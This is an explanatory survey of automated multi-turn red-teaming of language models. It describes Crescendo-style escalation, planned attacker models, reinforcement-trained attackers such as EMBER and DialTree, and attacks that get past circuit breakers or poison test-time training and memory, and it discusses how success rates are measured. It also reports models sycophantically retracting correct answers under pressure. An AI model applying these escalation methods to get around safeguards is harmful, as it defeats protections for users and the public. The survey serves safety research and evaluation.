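# Adversarial search over interaction sequences for harmful model states

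## Searching conversations for harmful states: the basic ideas

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before anyone exploits them. Red-teamers send a language model messages that might draw out behaviour the developer wants to prevent, such as help with a crime, and record the replies. Human testers still do some of this by hand, but much of it is now automated. One model writes the messages, the model under test (the target) replies, and another model or program (the judge) classifies each reply as harmful or not. Whoever or whatever chooses the messages is called the attacker, even if it is a safety researcher who works for the developer.

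The simplest automated red-teaming searches for a single prompt. The attacker takes a request that the target refuses and rewords it, or adds strange strings of characters to the end, until the target complies. Each attempt starts a new conversation, so the search misses behaviours that depend on earlier messages. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), strategic deception and blackmail among the behaviours that tend to appear only in particular contexts, often several turns into a conversation. To find these, an attacker has to search over sequences of messages, because the fifth message may work only after the four before it.

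### Harmful replies and harmful states

A harmful reply is a single message that the judge counts as harmful. A harmful state is a situation from which the target is likely to give a harmful reply to some request, whether or not it has given one yet. "State" here covers everything that determines the probabilities of the target's next reply: the visible conversation, any stored memories, and the model's current weights, the numbers that training has set. In symbols, a state s is harmful if there is some message u for which

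P(harmful reply | s, u) ≥ δ

where the tester picks the threshold δ.

A target's replies do not reliably show whether its state is harmful. A target may produce one harmful reply by chance from a state in which it would refuse 999 times out of 1,000. A conversation may also contain only innocent replies and still have reached a point where the next harmful request will work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this second case in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They picture each exchange as moving the model towards or away from a boundary between refusing and complying, so the model can cross it without any single message that looks like an attack. They cannot observe the model's internal position directly, so they use the dialogue history as a stand-in. They also noticed that an explicit refusal left in the history can make the target more defensive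 in later turns. A failed message can therefore make the attacker's later attempts harder, even if the target keeps nothing except the transcript.

### The search as a decision problem

There is a standard mathematical description for a series of choices with partly random consequences, the Markov decision process. Jao and Lampinen put red-teaming in this form, as do Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*. The parts are these:

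- The state is the conversation so far. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) adds the attacker's goal to it.
- The action is the attacker's next message.
- The transition is the target's reply, which is random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The old state, the message and the reply together make the new state.
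- The reward is the judge's verdict, for instance a score between 0 and 1. Belaire and colleagues subtract the harm score of the attacker's own message, so an attacker earns more for getting a bad reply to an innocent-looking question.
- The horizon is the largest number of turns in a conversation.
- The query budget is the number of calls to the target that the whole search may use.

The budget can be much larger than the horizon. Jao and Lampinen's conversations stop at 12 turns, but their search keeps four conversations going and tries two new messages in each at every turn, for a total of 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 replies.

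Even small versions of this problem are too large to search exhaustively. An attacker with only 100 candidate messages and five turns can form 100^5 = 10^10 ordered sequences, while a budget of 96 replies allows only 19 complete conversations of that length. Real attackers can write any text, and because replies are random, one try is not enough to tell whether a sequence works.

The ten billion sequences are all fixed, meaning that their messages are written in advance and sent whatever the target replies. An adaptive attacker chooses each message after seeing the earlier replies, so it needs a rule that gives a message for every possible history. Even if we only distinguish replies that concede something from replies that don't, a rule for five turns involves 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices. With 100 possible messages for each choice, there are 100^31 = 10^62 possible rules. The best adaptive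 rule is harder to find than the best fixed sequence, but it always does at least as well, because a fixed sequence is a rule that ignores the replies.

Fixed sequences are useful for controlled comparisons. To send identical queries to two versions of the same model, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) wrote every sequence in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* beforehand and left out the steps of an earlier attack that depended on the target's replies.

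Fixed sequences can become less effective at finding failures in newer models. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined a set of test conversations from February 2024 that try to talk a model out of a correct answer. Models released within a year passed nearly all of these tests, but attackers trained against the same models, using a method called EMBER, still found failures. But on a second task, which checks whether a model respects preferences the user stated earlier, the ready-made tests made Qwen3-8B fail in 35% of cases, compared with at most 20% for the trained attackers.

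### A correct sum, over three turns

In a harmless example, the attacker asks for 17 + 25 and the target correctly answers 42. The attacker has two messages left and wins if the target says its answer was wrong. All the probabilities here are invented.

The attacker's second message can either contradict the target's answer or ask whether language models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes. The contradiction gets an immediate retraction 10% of the time. If it fails, the target has defended its answer, and any third message gets a retraction only 5% of the time. The total chance of a retraction after contradicting the answer is therefore 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%.

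The question about slips never gets a retraction by itself. Half the time the target concedes that such slips happen, and the other half it insists that 42 is correct. After a concession, a flat contradiction gets a retraction 50% of the time and a polite request to check again gets one 20% of the time. After an insistent reply, the contradiction succeeds 5% of the time and the polite request 15%.

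| Plan for turns two and three | Retraction at turn two | Retraction by turn three |
|---|---|---|
| Contradict, then anything | 10% | 14.5% |
| Ask about slips, then request a check | 0% | 17.5% |
| Ask about slips, then contradict | 0% | 27.5% |
| Ask about slips, then choose according to the reply | 0% | 32.5% |

An attacker that scores each turn alone will contradict the target at turn two, because a 10% chance of success is better than none, but this leads to the worst plan in the table. The best fixed sequence nearly doubles that attacker's chance of success. The adaptive attacker does better still, because it switches to the polite request when the target insists. The concession represents the harmful state. Everything the target has said so far is true, but the attacker now has a message that works half the time.

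Real models can give way after first resisting pressure. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues print, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the men's champion at the 2021 Australian Open and kept to that answer when challenged, so the first challenge would count as a failure if scored by itself. After a second, angrier challenge, the model apologised and named someone else.

The usual remedy is to score a state by what it can lead to. Jao and Lampinen write the value of a state under the best possible play as

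V\*(s) = r(s) + γ max_u E[V\*(s′)]

Here r(s) is the judge's score for the latest exchange, s′ is the state after the next message and reply, E averages over the target's random replies, and max_u picks the message with the highest average. The discount γ shrinks rewards that come later. Belaire and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so an exchange that scores zero still has a value of 0.81 if it leads to a reply that scores 1 two turns later. They criticise several earlier multi-turn attackers for lacking any such forward-looking measure.

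The practical benefit is less clear than the algebra suggests. Jao and Lampinen estimated values from the target's internal activations and used them to choose which conversations to continue, testing 18 behaviours on three sizes of the open-weight model Gemma 3. The average highest judge score per audit, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 to 0.34 higher than with Petri, an auditing tool in which the attacker model decides when to continue and when to backtrack. Both methods used the same number of tokens. But maintaining several conversations and choosing among them at random gained 0.15 to 0.24 over Petri, and the value estimates added only another 0.06 to 0.10. The experiment included no version that ranked conversations by the current turn's score alone, so it didn't measure how much is lost by ignoring later turns.

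### Where the history is kept

A branching search has to return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Whether a tester can do this depends on where the target stores its history. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory systems, divides language model memory into the weights, the context window (the text the model can read at once) and an external store. For a tester, the context window is the visible transcript.

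State held in the transcript is easy to restore. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a stateless interface, where a developer's program sends the full conversation with every request, and OpenAI's *conversation state* guide also describes text generation requests as stateless. If the model is frozen and has no other memory, a tester can restore any earlier state by replaying the transcript up to that point. The replay must include the target's recorded replies, because asking the same questions again would produce new random replies and could lead to a different state.

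Petri gives its attacker a rollback command that returns the target to an earlier checkpoint. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the target keeps no trace of the abandoned branch, while the attacker retains all of it. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) goes further and resets the target before every message. The attacker still learns from turn to turn, but each message has to work on its own as a single prompt.

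An assistant with a memory store is harder to reset because it writes notes in one session and retrieves them in another. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that an assistant can use a planted false memory after the text that planted it is gone, so the transcript of the later session may contain no sign of the cause.

Weights normally stay fixed while people use a model, but under test-time training the service updates them on the inputs it receives. Feng and colleagues study a chat service that answers each query and then adjusts an adapter, a small set of extra weights, by the rule

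φ_t = U(φ_{t−1}, q_t)

where φ is the adapter, q_t the user's query at turn t and U the update. The target's reply appears nowhere in the rule. A query that the target refuses can therefore change the weights just as much as one it answers, and the attack P-TAP makes use of this. Updates need not persist, however. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, examine systems that restore the original weights after every request, so no changed weights carry over to the next one.

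A target may have persistent state, meaning memories or weight changes that outlast the turn that caused them. Two copies of such a target can have the same transcript but different chances of giving a harmful reply, so replaying the transcript after a refused attempt may not return the target to its earlier state. To restore that state, a tester needs to save a snapshot of the transcript, memory store and weights before the attempt and load it afterward.

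Rewinding agents that act on files and outside services requires restoring even more state. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents, covers local files, running processes and the affected remote services. Its rollback deliberately leaves the agent's context unchanged, including the record of what failed. This helps an agent recover from a mistake, but a tester would have to rewind the context too. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, checks every restored environment against recorded outputs and values before the model may act. It treats replaying a finished run as a separate operation, because a command that depends on the network can produce a different result the second time.

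### Counting successes

Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals that the attacker achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because each goal may have taken many attempts. For example, ASR@10 is the share of goals for which the judge labels at least one of ten sampled replies harmful.

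If each try at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 10% chance per try becomes 65% over ten tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each goal and the other had one. Over 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampled 50 replies to each at a very random setting, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

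In a conversation, the starting point of the retries also matters. Feng and colleagues draw ten replies to the last of 12 messages, all from one saved state. This takes ten extra calls and measures how dangerous that state is. Running the whole conversation ten times would take 120 calls and measure how reliably the messages lead to a dangerous state. Either result could be called ASR@10, so the figure means little without the number of retries, their starting point and the query budget.

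Papers should also report which judge they used and what score counts as a success. Feng and colleagues count 7 out of 10 as a success, while Li and colleagues require 5 out of 5. Judges also make mistakes, and each retry adds another chance of one. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one in a batch of ten about 18% of the time. Antonelli and colleagues found that standard judges overstated the attack success rate by up to 13 percentage points because they classified degenerate text as harmful.

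Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Their sample contained only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, so it left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the flagged replies are the ones that matter for measuring ASR, and false alarms especially inflated the ASR of an attack that made up to 10,000 tries per request. Schwinn and colleagues recommend multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm.

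## Crescendo: gradual escalation by an attacker model

In a Crescendo attack, the attacker starts with a harmless question related to its goal. It then asks for slightly more each turn, referring back to what the target just wrote. To get the target to retract the sum in the previous section, it might ask which kinds of arithmetic language models tend to get wrong, then ask for more detail on the second kind the target lists, and finally ask whether 17 + 25 is an example. The attacker rarely has to name its goal, and it needs no access to the target beyond sending it messages.

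Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft introduced the method in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), first testing it by hand. They tried ten tasks on each of seven chat services and models, with at most four attempts per task. If the target refused, they edited their last message and sent it again, or started over where the chat interface didn't allow editing. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and target, although in two of those the service's output filter reacted to the finished reply.

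### The search loop

Russinovich and colleagues then automated the attack with a program called Crescendomation, in which GPT-4 plays the attacker. Each run repeats these steps:

1. The attacker model writes a message. It has instructions, examples of successful attacks, the target's latest reply, and a log of its own earlier messages with summaries of the replies and their scores.
2. The program adds the message to the target's transcript and collects the reply.
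3. A judge checks for a refusal. If it finds one, the program deletes the refused message from the target's transcript, and the attacker tries a different message from the same point. The attacker's log keeps the failed message, marked as refused.
4. If the target didn't refuse, the reply stays in the transcript and another judge scores how fully it achieves the goal, from 0 to 100.
5. The run stops when the judge declares success, or after ten rounds.

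GPT-4 also judged the replies. It sometimes rated a reply as having completed the task but did not label it a success because it broke safety rules. The researchers added a second judge to catch these contradictions and checked the highest-scoring replies themselves.

The rollback in step 3 goes back only one message. If the conversation takes an unpromising direction without a refusal, the program can't return to an earlier turn, and it has no second conversation to switch to. It also doesn't estimate what a state might lead to, so any planning happens inside the attacker model. The researchers ran the procedure ten times per task, and each new run could try a different opening. In the published algorithm, a refused message still uses up one of a run's ten rounds, so ten runs make at most 100 calls to the target.

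How much the rollback helps depends on the task. With GPT-4 as the target, the program reached a 100% success rate on one political misinformation task without rollbacks, but a task involving extremist propaganda was difficult without them. Allowing 20 rounds instead of 10 partly compensated for the lack of rollbacks.

### The original results and later tests

The targets in the 2024 experiments are now old models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. On 50 harmful tasks, an average of 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 succeeded, and 49 tasks succeeded at least once in ten runs. Against Gemini Pro, the average was 82.6%, and all 50 tasks succeeded at least once. PAIR, which has a model refine a jailbreak prompt over many attempts, had the highest average among the competing methods on GPT-4, at 40.0%.

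Russinovich and colleagues report that Crescendo outperformed other methods by 29–61% on GPT-4, but they calculated these percentages by dividing the gap in scores by Crescendo's own score. The gap was 16 to 34 percentage points.

The Crescendo paper also reports a test in which messages from successful runs were sent, unchanged, to a different model. This turned an adaptive attack into a fixed sequence, and some messages no longer made sense because they referred to the first model's answers. The success rate was still at least 90% on one political task, but close to zero on some harder ones.

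Later tests of Crescendo had mixed results. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists an average success rate of 49.3% over six models, and only 14% on o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers. For GPT-4o it gives 62%, while *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives 46%, so the set-up matters as well as the target. The lowest Crescendo figure in *X-Teaming* is 12%, for a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training on multi-turn attacks.

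The largest of these tests used a much weaker attacker than GPT-4. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four open-weight models, using Llama 3.1 8B to write the messages, with a limit of eight turns and two rollbacks. The judge scored 69.6% of the runs as successful, and the successful ones took 3.3 turns on average.

Ozmen and Majumdar wanted to know whether the path of a conversation reveals early on if the attack will succeed. They turned each message into a vector and trained classifiers on the shape of the resulting path. These reached an AUROC of 0.991. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

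Nearly all of this came from the stopping rule. Failed runs always use all eight turns and successful ones usually stop early, so the classifier could rely on length. Cutting every conversation to six turns lowered the AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.70. Any comparison of successful and failed Crescendo transcripts has to account for this difference in length.

### Three other prompted attackers

Russinovich and colleagues liken Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-In-The-Door*, build an attack on this idea. Before the conversation starts, an assistant model writes a series of requests, each a little more harmful than the last. If the target refuses one, the program removes it and checks the target's last reply that wasn't a refusal. If that reply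 fell short of the request, the program asks the target to revise it. Otherwise it inserts a bridging request, halfway between the last one the target accepted and the one it refused. Across seven models, the attack succeeded on an average of 94% of goals from one benchmark and 91% from another, using about 16 queries per goal. Without the bridging and revision steps, success fell from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B and from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B. P-TAP also uses escalating queries, but as training data.

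ActorAttack, which Ren and colleagues later renamed ActorBreaker, approaches a harmful goal indirectly. A model lists people and things connected with the goal, such as historical figures, books or social movements, and starts a different conversation from each. In the arithmetic example, the attacker might start from a textbook famous for its misprints. The attacker then writes all its messages in advance by simulating both sides of the conversation. This assumes that language models trained on similar data will give similar answers. The messages are then fixed, except that an optional step rewords any the target refuses. With three conversations of at most five messages per goal, the attack's success rate averaged 77.7% over six models and reached 60% on o1-preview.

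X-Teaming does more planning. Before the first turn, a planner model writes a set of different plans for each goal, each with an invented speaker, a setting and a route from neutral topics to the request. An attacker model follows one plan at a time while a judge scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score drops, the program rewrites the message, and if a plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it. Rahman and colleagues report success rates of 94.3% on GPT-4o and, with a larger set of 50 plans per goal, 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also attacked the Llama model that had extra safety training on conversations from ActorAttack. ActorAttack succeeded against this model only 21.4% of the time, while X-Teaming succeeded 91.8% of the time.

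Much of the benefit of planning may come from more tries. In a separate test on the same defended model, success rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40. If each plan had the same independent chance of working, 40 plans would succeed 1 − (1 − 0.707)^4 = 99.3% of the time, so the extra plans did about as well as ordinary retries would. The different budgets also make it hard to rank the four attacks by their published scores. MT-JailBench, a later benchmark, compares their components under equal conditions.

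### Editing the conversation

Researchers can investigate why escalation works by changing the earlier turns and seeing whether the target still complies. Russinovich and colleagues did this with a short attack meant to make Llama 2 70B write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. They asked first for a short history of English profanity, then for a history of the word, and finally for a paragraph "using it". The model tends to begin refusals with "I" and compliant replies with "Sure", so they used the probability of "Sure" as a measure of success.

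| Messages sent | Success on the last message |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of profanity, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, paragraph | 17.3% |
| History of profanity, history of the word, paragraph | 99.9% |
| History of profanity, history of the word, paragraph (naming the word) | under 1% |

Removing the harmless opening question cuts success on the final request from 99.9% to 17.3%. The last row has the same opening as the row above it, but the final message names the word instead of saying "it", and the attack almost always fails. Because these comparisons change the conversation directly, they show that the earlier turns and the wording affect the reply. But they cover only one conversation with one model, and a reply's first word is only a rough guide to the rest.

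Weng and colleagues removed requests from their escalating sequence and found that the early ones mattered less than the later ones. The attack still worked well with only the later requests, as long as harmfulness rose smoothly, but it did much worse with only the first few requests followed by the last.

Li and colleagues built an attack called STAR to test their idea of a boundary between refusing and complying. An auxiliary model first softens the harmful request and invents a professional role to frame it. The attack then proceeds turn by turn and retries when the judge's score drops. Each message contains the whole history as text, so STAR can also edit the target's replies. When the target refuses a message, Crescendo deletes that message, while STAR keeps it and replaces the refusal with a harmless reply.

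To test the effect of conversation history, Li and colleagues kept the final message fixed and changed the turns before it. Reordering the earlier turns made the target much less likely to comply. Inserting a refusal also reduced compliance, especially when it came late in the conversation or replaced the first turn. Shortening the history reduced compliance too, but compliance was lower when the last two turns were kept than when only the last one was, which is hard to explain by a simple build-up of pressure.

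These experiments changed only the history, so they are good evidence that the history affects the reply. They are weaker evidence that gradual escalation in particular has an effect, because shuffling a conversation also makes it less coherent.

STAR's results suggest that the accumulated conversation history accounts for only part of the attack's success. Against Llama 3 8B, the full attack succeeded on 94% of the 100 requests in the benchmark JailbreakBench. Removing the history, so that every message was a separate prompt, lowered this by 25.5 percentage points, more than removing any other component. Even without the history, repeated attempts with softer wording and a professional role succeeded on about 68% of the requests.

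### Looking inside the model

The other approach is to measure how the target's representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, change as the conversation escalates. Much of this work concerns circuit breakers, a defence that changes a model's weights to disrupt its internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text.

To install a circuit breaker, developers fine-tune a copy of the model on two sets of examples. On harmless examples, they train the copy to keep the same representations as the original. On harmful ones, they penalise it by

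max(0, cos(R_original, R_new))

where R_original and R_new are the two models' representations of the same harmful text, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. The penalty reaches zero when the two are at right angles. A model trained this way can no longer continue harmful text normally, and its reply may turn into gibberish.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested this defence against automated Crescendo. The defence had reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% in its developers' tests. But the judge scored 54.2% of the Crescendo runs against a defended Llama 3 8B as successful, compared with 64.2% for the undefended model.

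The researchers planned 20 runs for each of ten goals, with up to ten turns and ten rollbacks per run. Success rates against the defended model ranged from 7.1% for one goal to 94.4% for another. Neither figure is possible with 20 runs, so the rates must exclude some runs. The judge's verdicts also didn't always match the researchers' own, so they based their closer analysis on five successful attacks they had carried out by hand.

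Bullwinkel and colleagues took the final harmful reply from each conversation and fed it back into the model with more or less of the preceding conversation. They trained a small classifier on single-turn examples, where it was over 99% accurate, and used it to label the model's representation of each token in the reply as harmful or benign. As they included more of the earlier turns, the classifier generally labelled fewer tokens as harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share labelled harmful rose sharply.

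The researchers suggest that each Crescendo message lacks explicitly harmful context, so the model's representations stay in a region associated with harmless text and neither the refusal training nor the circuit breaker takes effect. The experiment supports the claim about representations better than the claim that they explain why the defenses fail. The reply was the same each time, so the added context must have caused the change in representation. But the researchers didn't alter the representations directly to see whether this made the model comply or refuse. They also caution that the classifier may be detecting some other difference between its training examples and the Crescendo conversations.

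Russinovich and colleagues attributed Crescendo's success largely to the target's tendency to follow text it wrote itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues found only partial support for this. They pasted each conversation into a single user message, so the target no longer appeared to have written any of it. The representations hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. Hiding the content of the target's earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations, but made much less difference in others.

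Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, used three attacks (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each of 100 harmful goals with a harmless goal on the same topic, so that they wouldn't mistake the topic for the harm. They ran each attack 20 times per goal, for up to ten turns each time. They separately averaged the model's representations of harmful and harmless conversations, taken at the end of the attacker's message, and used the difference between the averages as a "harmfulness direction". To test it, they measured how well it separated 50 new harmful goals from 50 harmless ones.

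The separation improved as the conversations went on and was usually best when the model had the full history. It generally got worse when Husieva and Alvarez removed the history or pasted it all into one message. The three attacks produced noticeably different directions, and X-Teaming's was the least like the others. None of them lined up closely with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding harmfulness from the model, which may represent a conversation as harmful and comply anyway.

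The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues. They examined the target's reply with a classifier trained on single prompts, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the attacker's message with directions derived from multi-turn attacks. A classifier trained on single prompts could easily miss a sign of harm that is present in the model's representations.

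Husieva and Alvarez describe their findings as correlational. Later messages in an attack may be more explicit, which would make them easier to tell apart regardless of what the model does with the information. Their comparison of successful and failed attacks may also partly reflect conversation length, because an attack that stops at its first success tends to be shorter.

Li and colleagues also measured Llama 3 8B's activations along a direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusal by showing that models stopped refusing when it was suppressed. A direct harmful request scored 2.35 along this direction in the final layer. With STAR, the score was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. About 94% of the fall happened in the first turn, before there was any conversation to build on. This fits STAR's high success rate without a history, and suggests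 that its opening contributes more to its success than the later escalation.

The evidence is again correlational and comes from a single model. Li and colleagues didn't restore the refusal signal during an attack to see whether the target would start refusing again. They also note that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing produce low scores, so a low score can't by itself explain why the target gave a harmful reply.

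## EMBER and DialTree: attackers trained on whole conversations

Crescendo and the other attackers in the previous section use language models with fixed weights, so succeeding in one conversation doesn't make them better at the next goal. Other researchers train the attacker. It holds thousands of conversations with a target, and an algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make messages like those in the successful conversations more likely.

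Huang and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Stanford University, trained EMBER in this way and compared it with simpler ways of finding failures. They sort the methods into three families by how they use the target:

- **Prior knowledge only:** people or a language model write the test conversations without consulting the target. Benchmarks made of fixed conversations belong here.
- **Offline interaction:** the method learns from the target's replies, but not from replies to the messages it is trying to improve. One version fine-tunes a model to guess which message produced a given reply. A prompted model that reads the earlier turns before writing the next message also counts.
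- **Online interaction:** the attacker sends its own messages, sees how they score and changes its weights accordingly. EMBER belongs here.

The formal goal is the same for all of them. Each test has an objective, such as getting the target to retract a correct answer, and a judge's rubric r, which returns 1 if the behaviour occurred in the messages x and replies y and 0 if it didn't. Many different messages may work, so Huang and colleagues don't look for a single best sequence. They look for a probability distribution D over messages that makes

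P(r(x₁…xₙ, y₁…yₙ) = 1), with the messages drawn from D,

as high as possible. In EMBER, D is a language model.

### Learning from a group of conversations

EMBER's training follows group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that became popular for training models on mathematics. (The experiments used a related algorithm, BNPO.) One round has four steps:

1. The attacker starts from the same opening several times and produces a group of conversations. They branch only at the first new message. After that, each conversation continues with one message and one reply per turn, so their number doesn't grow.
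2. The rubric scores each conversation.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, which gives each conversation an advantage A = (r − μ)/σ.
4. The algorithm makes the attacker's tokens more likely if their conversation has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one, with a limit on the size of each step. It skips the target's tokens, because the attacker didn't write them.

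Suppose the attacker holds four conversations about 17 + 25 and the target retracts its answer in one of them. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which have a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. The successful conversation therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failed one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If all four conversations fail, the rewards are identical, so the attacker has no difference to learn from and its weights don't change.

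Huang and colleagues ran into two problems when they extended this from one message to several. The attacker tended to send the same message every turn, and the target repeated its reply, so they added a penalty for strings of words that appear in consecutive messages. The number of possible conversations also grows quickly with length, so they had the attacker write down a general strategy before each message. The probability of a message x is then the sum over strategies s of P(s)P(x | s). In a test on Mistral 7B, telling the attacker its objective raised success from below 10% to about 40%, and adding the strategy step raised it to almost 80%. Giving it examples of strategies didn't help further.

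### What EMBER found

Huang and colleagues trained a separate attacker, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, for each target and task. The retraction task starts from 73 factual or commonsense questions that the target has answered correctly. The preference task uses 20 conversations in which the user has mentioned something like a dietary restriction, and tests whether the target later ignores it. In the jailbreaking task, the attacker tries to elicit 574 harmful strings from the target, with no earlier conversation.

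The table gives success rates averaged over the five targets.

| Method | Retraction | Preference | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed tests | 4.4% | 25.0% | none used |
| Prompted attacker, no training | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on ordinary chats | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| EMBER, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| EMBER, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

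Huang and colleagues report averages of 45%, 19% and 77%, using a few thousand queries to the target. The averages use whichever version of EMBER did better on each target. In the jailbreaking task, the one-message version is an ordinary single-prompt attack, and it accounts for nearly all of the 77%. EMBER's best-known result on harmful content therefore provides little evidence about attacks that span a conversation.

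The two-message version found failures in later turns that the one-message version missed. But on Mistral 7B, success at the retraction task fell as the number of generated messages rose from one to three. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because longer conversations make it harder to work out which message to reward, and because an untrained attacker tends to produce direct challenges rather than ones that first lead the target away from the subject.

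The 4.4% average failure rate on the existing retraction tests comes almost entirely from Mistral 7B, which failed 20.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B and the three Qwen3 models each failed at most 1.4%, but EMBER made them fail in 21% to 52% of cases, so they still had the underlying weakness even though the published tests now rarely exposed it.

On the preference task, the fixed tests beat EMBER on all three smaller targets, including Qwen3-8B. On the two larger Qwen3 models, the fixed tests found failures in only 5% of cases, and EMBER did better. With 20 conversations, each one accounts for five percentage points, so small differences mean little. But a tester who had dropped the fixed tests would have missed many failures.

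EMBER also tends to settle on one kind of message. For the retraction task, it learned to accuse the target of having just said something wrong, whatever the question. Training on a single question was enough to reach 30% on average across all 73 questions. EMBER is therefore efficient for showing that a weakness exists but poor for listing a model's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues got more variety by training several attackers on different questions.

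The fine-tuned attacker needed 10 to 100 times as much data as EMBER, but a developer can reuse it for any number of objectives, while EMBER has to start again for each one.

### DialTree: branching at every turn

DialTree, the method in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, comes from researchers at Georgia Tech, Oracle and the University of Pennsylvania. Its attacker first learns the required format from 397 example conversations, then trains with a form of GRPO in which the conversation can branch at every turn.

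At each turn, the attacker writes four candidate messages for every conversation still running, each with some private reasoning about strategy. The target answers all of them. If a safety classifier judges a reply harmful, that branch ends as a success. From the other branches, the program removes those where the attacker broke the required format or drifted off topic, and if too many remain, it keeps a random selection. Without this pruning, five turns would take 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 replies for a single goal. Each surviving path through the tree counts as one conversation, with a reward of 1 if it contains a harmful reply and 0 otherwise.

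Branching gives the algorithm better comparisons. Suppose the attacker in the arithmetic example tries two openings and two follow-ups to each, and only one of the four conversations succeeds. The follow-up in the successful conversation again gets an advantage of 1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. Each opening gets the sum of its two conversations' advantages, so the one that led to the success gets 1.15 and the other gets −1.15. The attacker learns that the first of these openings was good even though one of its follow-ups failed.

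Training unexpectedly disrupted the attacker's output format. Without a remedy, nearly all its conversations were malformed within 40 training steps. About 60% of early conversations had negative advantages, so the updates lowered the probability of everything in them, including the markers that separate reasoning from message. The researchers solved this by leaving the format markers out of the update whenever a conversation had a negative advantage. Leaving them out of every update only delayed the collapse to about 60 steps.

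In the main test, DialTree's trained attacker had one five-turn conversation per goal, with no branching. Averaged over 12 target models, all from 2025 or earlier, it succeeded on 81.5% of 200 goals, compared with 37.3% for X-Teaming, the next best method. (X-Teaming scored 48% on GPT-4o with one attempt per goal, about half the figure its developers reported when allowing many plans per goal.) DialTree's attacker was trained only against Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, but it succeeded 71% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet. An attacker can evidently learn on a small model and then use the same approach on a much larger one.

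The researchers measured how much each part contributed, using a smaller version on three targets. The full method had an average success rate of 76%. Removing branching lowered this by 9.8 percentage points, while removing pruning, which discards bad conversations, lowered it by 25, so pruning contributed more. Success rose as the researchers allowed up to five turns, then fell slightly at seven. They attribute the drop to the reward, which is given only once per conversation and doesn't identify which messages were useful.

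### Which message earned the result?

The credit assignment problem is deciding how much each step contributed to a final result. EMBER gives every message in a conversation the same advantage. Training therefore makes a pointless second message more likely if the conversation succeeded, and a clever opening less likely if the attacker failed to build on it.

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly messages contribute to an attack's success. They took finished conversations, deleted one earlier message along with its reply, and had the target answer the final message again. When the original attack had succeeded, 47.1% of the deletions made the final reply harmless. When it had failed, 5.9% of the deletions made it succeed, so the deleted turn had been preventing the attack from succeeding.

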